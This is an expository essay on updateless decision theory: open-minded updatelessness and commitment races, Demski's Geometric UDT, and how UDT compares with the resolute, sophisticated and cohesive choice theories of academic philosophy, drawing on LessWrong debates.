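Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule for awareness growth, requires the agent to keep the ratios between the probabilities of its old, mutually exclusive possibilities. If you thought A was twice as likely as B, you should still think so after conceiving of C. The rule doesn't determine how probable C is. It therefore doesn't help Alice at all, since she began with only one type of predictor and has no ratio to keep.

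The rule can go wrong even where it applies. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief revision for growing awareness*, argue that it is compelling only under the assumptions its advocates make and is not a general requirement of rationality. A new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose Alice thought the predictor equally likely to turn up in a sports car or a family car. She then conceives of crazy predictors, gives them a probability of 0.2, and assumes that they all drive sports cars. Her probability should now be 0.6 for a sports car and 0.4 for a family car, so the ratio between them has changed even though she had already thought of both.

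Philosophers haven't agreed on a replacement. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) applies the standard arguments for Bayesian updating to awareness growth. These arguments all support the same rule for responding to evidence, but different rules for responding to new possibilities, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson denies that Bayesianism needs amending. On this view, an agent whose awareness grows draws finer distinctions within possibilities it already had.

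De Canson's view suggests a simpler solution, which a commenter on the 2023 paper also proposed. Alice could reserve some probability from the start for "something I haven't thought of" and commit more cautiously. One of the three authors agreed that she should, and that this could prevent some bad commitments. But Alice still has to decide what to do when "something" turns into a specific hypothesis, and she can't determine from a vague reserve of probability whether *p* is above or below 1/10.

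Macé and colleagues also want agents to be able to revise their priors when they discover better principles for setting them. An early AGI might start with a prior that isn't based on any reasonable principle. They admit it isn't clear whether good principles exist for logical questions, such as the value of an uncomputed digit of π.

### Whether the race starts again

Kokotajlo objected in the comments that open-mindedness leaves the original problem in place, because agents can influence one another's awareness. If I know that you are open-minded, I can commit to an outrageous threat that you had never thought anyone would make. You then revise your prior to include people like me, and you give in. Agents would therefore still race to make such commitments. However, Kokotajlo found it plausible that refusing to update on empirical evidence would make things somewhat better.

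One co-author replied that an Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have swerved, so open-mindedness leaves her no worse off than full awareness would. Others have an incentive to make her aware only of things she would have wanted to know about from the start. An agent also no longer has to fear that further thinking will weaken its commitments, because it aims to follow the plan its better-informed self would have chosen.

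This answers part of the objection. Kokotajlo's threat works if seeing it makes you think such threats are common, but an open-minded agent has to use the probability it should have given them before it met one. That is hard to do honestly when the threat is what gave you the idea. An adversary can also choose what to reveal. Suppose a fully aware Alice would set *p* at 0.05, but she sets it at 0.5 when the crazy type is the only new possibility she has thought of. A predictor who shows her only that possibility can make her swerve when her fully aware self would have dared. The author's reply compares her with a fully aware agent, but one new idea doesn't make her fully aware.

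Another commenter argued that any way of revoking a commitment loses value in the classic game, unless some opponents are irrational. The author answered that "crazy" opponents needn't be irrational. They may prefer a crash to backing down, or they may have committed to a principle of fairness that Alice has never considered. The commenter also pointed out that a normal opponent who managed to commit first behaves exactly like a crazy one, so *p* is higher in a commitment race than it first appears. As more agents commit early, Alice should swerve more often, which increases what agents gain by committing early.

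An open-minded agent might also decide to become closed-minded. According to Macé and colleagues, it would want to do this only if open-mindedness took more computation, if the agent expected open-mindedness to lead to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or if others responded differently to the two kinds of agent. Their example is a closed-minded plan that others can simulate more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment.

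Chicken already meets the last condition, since the normal predictor swerves for a closed-minded Alice and dares against an open-minded one. If Alice is sure that she faces a normal predictor and suspects that some future idea might make her swerve, she has a reason to close her mind now. An early AGI in a commitment race would be in much the same position. The paper gives a good account of how an agent should reconsider its commitments, but it doesn't yet show that an agent under pressure would choose to keep the ability to reconsider them. The authors said they might write a follow-up on this question.

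### Demski's defence

Abram Demski took up the idea for a different reason in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024). He worries less about possibilities the prior leaves out than about strange ones it contains. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, but an updateless agent keeps giving weight to every world in that prior, including worlds it has good evidence it isn't in.

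Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50 per cent chance to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for planning to behave as if they updated. An agent with this prior will refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth if the reward is big enough, even though the lizards don't exist. A commenter replied that worlds that punish a behaviour might balance those that reward it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but didn't expect everything to cancel out.

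In another example, the counterfactual mugger returns every week and cites the same coin toss. An agent following UDT keeps paying the $100 forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, though several commenters were happy to keep paying.

Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent acts on a prior that it has updated on everything it learned up to some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward without limit. It can be updateless about recent news, but it eventually takes every fact into account. It might pay the mugger for a while but would eventually stop. Demski doesn't fully endorse the condition and uses it mainly to show that an agent following UDT can refuse to learn.

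This goes further than the 2023 paper, in which an open-minded Alice changes her prior when she thinks of a new possibility, but never because of evidence about which possibility is true. Demski would let some evidence change it too. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the 2023 authors recalled that the original idea was to revise the prior only through awareness of new possibilities and through "philosophy", meaning reflection on how to set priors.

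Demski's main argument is closer to the second of these. Suppose we could build an updateless AI with human values and wanted to give it the human prior, but had only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. We would want the AI to find out which was correct and use it, rather than stay at 50–50 forever. Demski thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we ought to endorse. The usual objection is that an agent that expects to change its prior has a reason to rewrite itself so that it can't. Demski answers that this assumes the agent trusts its current prior, and that an agent shouldn't trust a prior that is broad and naive.

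### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski gave a concrete version in November 2025. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), an AI doesn't know whether humans value puppies or rainbows and thinks the two equally likely. It will find out within three seconds of being switched on. Making rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Demski also considers values that extend to the world that didn't come about, so that puppy-lovers would also want puppies in the world where humans love rainbows. The expected values are:

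| Policy | Values cover only the actual world | Values cover both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, an agent using ordinary UDT makes whatever humans turn out to value. In the second, it always makes rainbows, even after learning that humans love puppies.

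Demski's solution is to have the hypotheses bargain. Each is guaranteed at least what it would get from an agent that updates normally, and the AI chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains above that level. This guarantee rules out "always make rainbows", which would give the puppy hypothesis 0 instead of its guaranteed 90. With these numbers, neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the AI's best policy is to make what humans value.

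One commenter thought that making rainbows was the right answer, because an agent that doesn't care which world it is in should make whatever takes fewer resources. Demski replied that bargaining serves the agent's true values better, whichever they are, even if it does worse by the agent's current estimate. That leaves open whether an agent should aim for the highest expected value or insure itself against being badly wrong about what it values.

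The proposal also fails when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Nothing can benefit both, so the product of the gains is always zero, and the AI has no reason to make even improvements that would benefit all the other hypotheses. Demski acknowledges this and expects such opposites to be common in systems built with machine learning.

Geometric UDT starts from a list of hypotheses, so a hypothesis that nobody has thought of plays no part in the bargaining. Demski has therefore developed the question of which prior to trust much further than the 2023 paper's question of what to do when the list gets longer. Demski's May 2026 edit of LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* topic page reflects this shift, defining the idea as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The page lists the 2023 paper and Demski's two posts, but no follow-up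 by Macé, Clifton and Kollin.

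## Updatelessness and its counterparts in academic philosophy

The July 2023 paper is about an agent that has already decided to be updateless. Kollin discussed whether that decision makes sense in two comment threads on LessWrong. In one, Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), had asked why academics had neither taken up nor rediscovered Dai's ideas. The other was under Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, which probably came after the paper because it discusses open-minded updatelessness. Kollin's comments from the two threads alternate on the LessWrong page *All of SMK's Comments + Replies*, which suggests that Kollin wrote them at about the same time.

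In the post, Dai wrote that academia clearly had blind spots and asked how big they were. Another commenter, Sami, replied that academics might ask the same about LessWrong, and Kollin called Sami's comment "entirely fair". Kollin thought philosophers rarely discuss UDT because nobody has stated it rigorously or published a paper on it. Kollin also thought it unclear how much UDT differs from older ideas, namely Edward McClennen's resolute choice (1990) and Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010).

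### Sophisticated, resolute and cohesive choice

Counterfactual mugging shows how these ideas differ. A policy of paying is worth an expected $4,950 before the coin toss, but after a loss it costs the agent $100.

A naive chooser picks whatever plan looks best at the moment, without considering whether it will carry the plan out. It plans to pay, loses the toss, and then refuses. The predictor foresees the refusal, so the agent would have received nothing even if it had won the toss.

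A sophisticated chooser starts from the last decision and works backwards. It sees that it would refuse to pay after losing, because paying could no longer gain it anything. Since it can't expect to carry out a plan to pay, it plans from the start to refuse.

A resolute chooser adopts the plan it prefers at the outset and sticks to it, even if another act later looks better. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) shows that for any agent whose preferences violate one of two standard conditions, there is a decision tree in which three further conditions force the agent to abandon its plan. One of the three is separability, which requires an agent to evaluate the rest of a plan as if the decision began at the point it has reached. A resolute chooser gives up separability, so it can still take its earlier plan into account.

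Kollin stresses that resolute choice is much more permissive than updatelessness. It requires the agent to prefer the same plan whether it makes its choices one at a time or all at once, and not to change its preferred plan along the way, but it doesn't require the agent to maximise expected value. For example, a resolute agent could rank plans by their worst outcome. The worst outcome is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so this agent resolves to refuse and then refuses.

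Cohesive decision theory requires following the plan with the highest expected value by the agent's initial beliefs, so the agent pays. The theory's causal and evidential versions agree here as long as the prediction comes after the point from which the agent compares plans.

| Type of chooser | Plan before the toss | Act after losing | Value before the toss | Keeps to its plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
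| Naive | Pay | Refuses | $0 | No |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | Refuses | $0 | Yes |
| Resolute, maximising expected value | Pay | Pays | $4,950 | Yes |
| Cohesive | Pay | Pays | $4,950 | Yes |

### How much of UDT philosophers already had

Kollin matched the academic theories to Garrabrant's scheme. The causal version of cohesive decision theory is basically updateless CDT, and the evidential version is basically updateless EDT. Combining cohesive decision theory with a version of CDT that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn published in 2012 would give something like FDT. Kollin considers Spohn's version similar to treating the agent as an algorithm.

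Dai accepted the first two matches but pointed out that no academic seemed to have put all the pieces together. *Cheating Death in Damascus* cites both Meacham and Spohn. Dai argued that its authors had searched the literature and would have mentioned a close match to UDT, and that the journal's reviewers hadn't told them to use an existing theory's name. Dai also corrected Kollin by noting that UDT was originally evidential and that Yudkowsky preferred the causal form.

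On priority alone, Dai seems to be right, since Kollin's own recipe for something like FDT combines the work of two philosophers who hadn't combined it themselves. But Kollin also asked what was so special about the combination, because decision theories can differ in many ways besides the three usually discussed on LessWrong, and it wasn't clear why philosophers should focus on those three. Dai answered that the combination had seemed to solve many open problems at once. People on LessWrong were excited at first, then found more and more problems with no clear fix, and Dai had expected at least some academics to do the same.

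Dai largely conceded the point about rigour. Kollin had quoted the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who was unsure whether these proposals were a real competitor to existing theories or "just some intriguing ideas" that might lead to one. Dai said that nobody had found a rigorous formulation of UDT without serious open problems, and that researchers on LessWrong mostly saw it as a promising direction rather than a good decision theory as it stands. Dai added that FDT had been published and seemed close enough, and mentioned disliking writing academic papers.

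Functional decision theory, a related theory, was also difficult to publish. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on it and published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had recommended that the journal let them resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round and still had serious problems. Schwarz explains why the theory has had trouble gaining traction and, separately, why he thinks it is wrong.

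Lack of rigour can't be the whole explanation, though. Meacham, an academic philosopher, published cohesive decision theory in a paper, and Kollin doubted that philosophers discuss it much. Kokotajlo, who had just been told that the theory was close to UDT, replied that "the mystery remains". Kollin suggested that Meacham uses the theory mainly to rebut a claim about agents who can't bind themselves, and discusses its wider interest only in a footnote.

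Philosophers may also find the idea unattractive. Kollin had the impression that most of them consider resolute choice irrational or senseless, at least as a rule based on preference. This seems a better explanation than a lack of rigour for the neglect of theories that philosophers have stated carefully. Kollin told Dai that most philosophers probably don't share Dai's intuitions, and that Dai "could just be wrong about what the open problems are". Dai was trying to keep an open mind about that.

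### Whether a sophisticated chooser is stable

Soto's post gives a common LessWrong argument for updatelessness. Before the toss, followers of CDT and EDT would commit to paying, but after losing they would refuse. Soto calls this dynamic instability because earlier and later versions of the agent seem to work against each other.

Kollin objected that this isn't quite right if "stability" means dynamic consistency, the usual academic term for sticking to one's plans. According to Kollin, the standard philosophical theory of dynamic choice is sophisticated choice, which "would not pay but is still dynamically consistent". A sophisticated chooser never planned to pay, so it breaks no plan by refusing, and the argument applies only to the naive chooser.

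Dai replied with a different test, namely whether an agent that could rewrite itself to use any decision theory would keep the one it has. A sophisticated chooser fails this test because, before hearing how the coin fell, it would turn itself into an agent that pays. It would give up any sum below $4,950 for a device that forced it to pay after losing, since the best plan it can trust itself to keep without the device is worth nothing.

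Kollin recognised this test from philosophy, where a decision theory is called self-recommending if it permits choosing itself when used to choose among decision theories. Kollin had been thinking about how to extend Richard Pettigrew's 2023 work on the idea to theories of dynamic choice. They didn't think the answer was immediately clear, since it might depend on how one interprets sophistication and resoluteness, but agreed that sophistication might undermine itself.

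Soto then explained that a theory is "dynamically stable" if it always recommends the same actions as its resolute version. Kollin found that "a bit question-begging" and asked whether Soto considered instability a problem for rationality at all. On Soto's definition, a sophisticated chooser is unstable because it sometimes acts differently from a resolute one, so someone who doesn't already think agents should be resolute has no reason to see instability as a flaw.

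Dai's test doesn't settle the matter either. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem if you can do so before the prediction. But binding yourself turns your later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. Likewise, in counterfactual mugging, the fact that it was worth binding yourself before the toss doesn't show what you should do if you are free to choose after losing. Elsewhere, Schwarz suggests that perhaps we shouldn't take a hypothetical choice between plans so seriously when judging the choices an agent actually faces.

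### Three questions about updatelessness

In the thread with Dai, Kollin complained that discussions of decision theory on LessWrong often conflate three questions: whether updatelessness is rationally compelling, whether we should build AI to be updateless, and whether advanced AI will commit to it. Kollin expected the answers to differ, and credited the underlying distinction to the philosopher Elliott Thornley. *There are no coherence theorems* separates two similar claims: that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy them.

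On the first question, Kollin had "not seen a good case for why it would be rational to pay". This is compatible with his having co-written a paper on updateless agents, since one can work out how such an agent should revise its plans, and worry about what it might commit to, without thinking that rationality requires updatelessness.

Dai was less committed to paying than Kollin had assumed. Dai wasn't sure about paying either, and saw the case as an interesting puzzle, but was more confident that we should build AIs that pay. When asked whether it was also unclear that we should build such AIs, Kollin had no answer.

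Someone might give different answers because a developer choosing how to build an AI is in the position of an agent before the toss. If the AI is going to face counterfactual muggings, one that pays will earn $4,950 per game on average. A person who has already lost the toss may care only about their own money in the actual world. Dai calls such values indexical, and says that UDT's recommendations look bizarre to many people because its utility function cannot include these values. Dai suspected that philosophers take indexical values more for granted, while for AIs they are probably irrelevant or undesirable.

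Dai's argument about self-modification mainly concerns the third question. If an AI expects counterfactual muggings and can rewrite itself, it has an incentive to become updateless about them. But Soto doubts that most advanced AIs would end up equally updateless. An agent that acts on its prior relies heavily on that prior being right. It might do worse in complex environments than an agent that responds to what it learns, although other agents can exploit one that always responds. Soto also thinks that agents with different priors could adopt incompatible policies and fail to coordinate.

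### The case for paying

Yudkowsky defended updatelessness in the comments on Soto's post. He wrote that an updateless agent responds to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted, rather than avoiding information. The agent may therefore pass up the act that is best in the branch of events it finds itself in, but Yudkowsky denied that choosing that act was ever the principle of rational choice. His reply makes the disagreement clear but gives a sceptic little reason to accept updatelessness.

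A LessWrong commenter offered a variant in which paying looks much better. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100 and then hands over $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900, and one that always refuses gets nothing. This is a good reason to pay in the variant but not in the original game, because in the variant the agent gets the money in the actual world. An ordinary follower of EDT could pay in the variant after seeing the coin, because paying is evidence that it would also have paid on the other result. After losing the original game, paying isn't evidence of any gain.

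*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* instead treats paying as a way of cooperating with your past self, which it considers a reason from outside decision theory. The recommendations stay the same but should be easier to accept, because following them resembles keeping a promise. This doesn't give Kollin the missing argument, because one still has to explain why a person who made no promise owes their past self anything.

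Abram Demski has more recently written a defense of UDT for friends who remain unconvinced. He distinguishes a decision-point, which consists of an agent's current beliefs and available acts, from a decision problem, which can be used to test different decision procedures. A problem can involve running a procedure more than once, as when the predictor works out what an agent would do after losing.

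Demski requires problems to be calibrated, meaning that the beliefs they give the agent match what actually happens. The Smoking Lesion can fail this test. A CDT agent that knows it and others like it will smoke can't also believe that the usual link between smoking and cancer applies to it. Counterfactual mugging passes one version of the test. If we then judge procedures by their average result, one that pays gets $4,950 and one that refuses gets nothing, so UDT wins.

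Demski also considers a stricter version, in which an agent that the predictor imagines has to know that it might be imaginary. Suppose the predictor imagines the agent losing whenever the agent actually wins. An agent told that it has lost would then have an even chance of being imaginary. If it cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is $4,950 again. An agent that updates in the ordinary way would therefore pay, even without UDT.

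The argument from average results is most convincing as an answer to Kollin's second question, about what to build. Demski goes further and rejects the compromise in which UDT evaluates policies while CDT and EDT evaluate single acts. He argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't put those decisions in conflict. But he allows an agent to refuse the mugger if the agent wants money in the real world rather than in some other one. This is close to Dai's point about indexical values, and Kollin can still doubt that rationality requires everyone to pay. Demski also concedes that UDT has a disadvantage, because it needs a prior, while EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs and preferences, and CDT needs those plus causal information.

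### Incomplete preferences

An updateless agent needs a best plan to follow. Completeness, the condition that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, would help guarantee that such a plan exists. In what appears to be a later comment, Kollin wrote that completeness is "clearly not a requirement of rationality", citing work by Robert Aumann and Richard Bradley.

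Kollin had pointed Dai to the section on resolute choice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*. The same entry describes an agent called Kay, whose preferences are incomplete. Kay doesn't think either of two options is better. If she thought they were equally good, she would prefer the first after a slight improvement, but she doesn't. If two plans are related in this way, neither is best, so you can't choose between them by following the plan that was best by your prior.

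The usual argument for completeness is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. Kay might swap the improved first option for the second, and then the second for the unimproved first. She has no preference against either swap, but ends up with something worse than she started with. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that money-pump arguments depend on an assumption that is probably false. Kay could also avoid the loss by planning from the start never to end up with the unimproved option, and resolutely keeping to that plan.

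Kollin has also objected to the way people use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that an agent whose preferences meet certain axioms, including completeness, can be represented as maximising expected utility. Kollin pointed out that immunity to money pumps isn't one of those axioms, and that the theorem is arguably about preferences rather than behaviour. Showing that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms therefore requires a separate argument.
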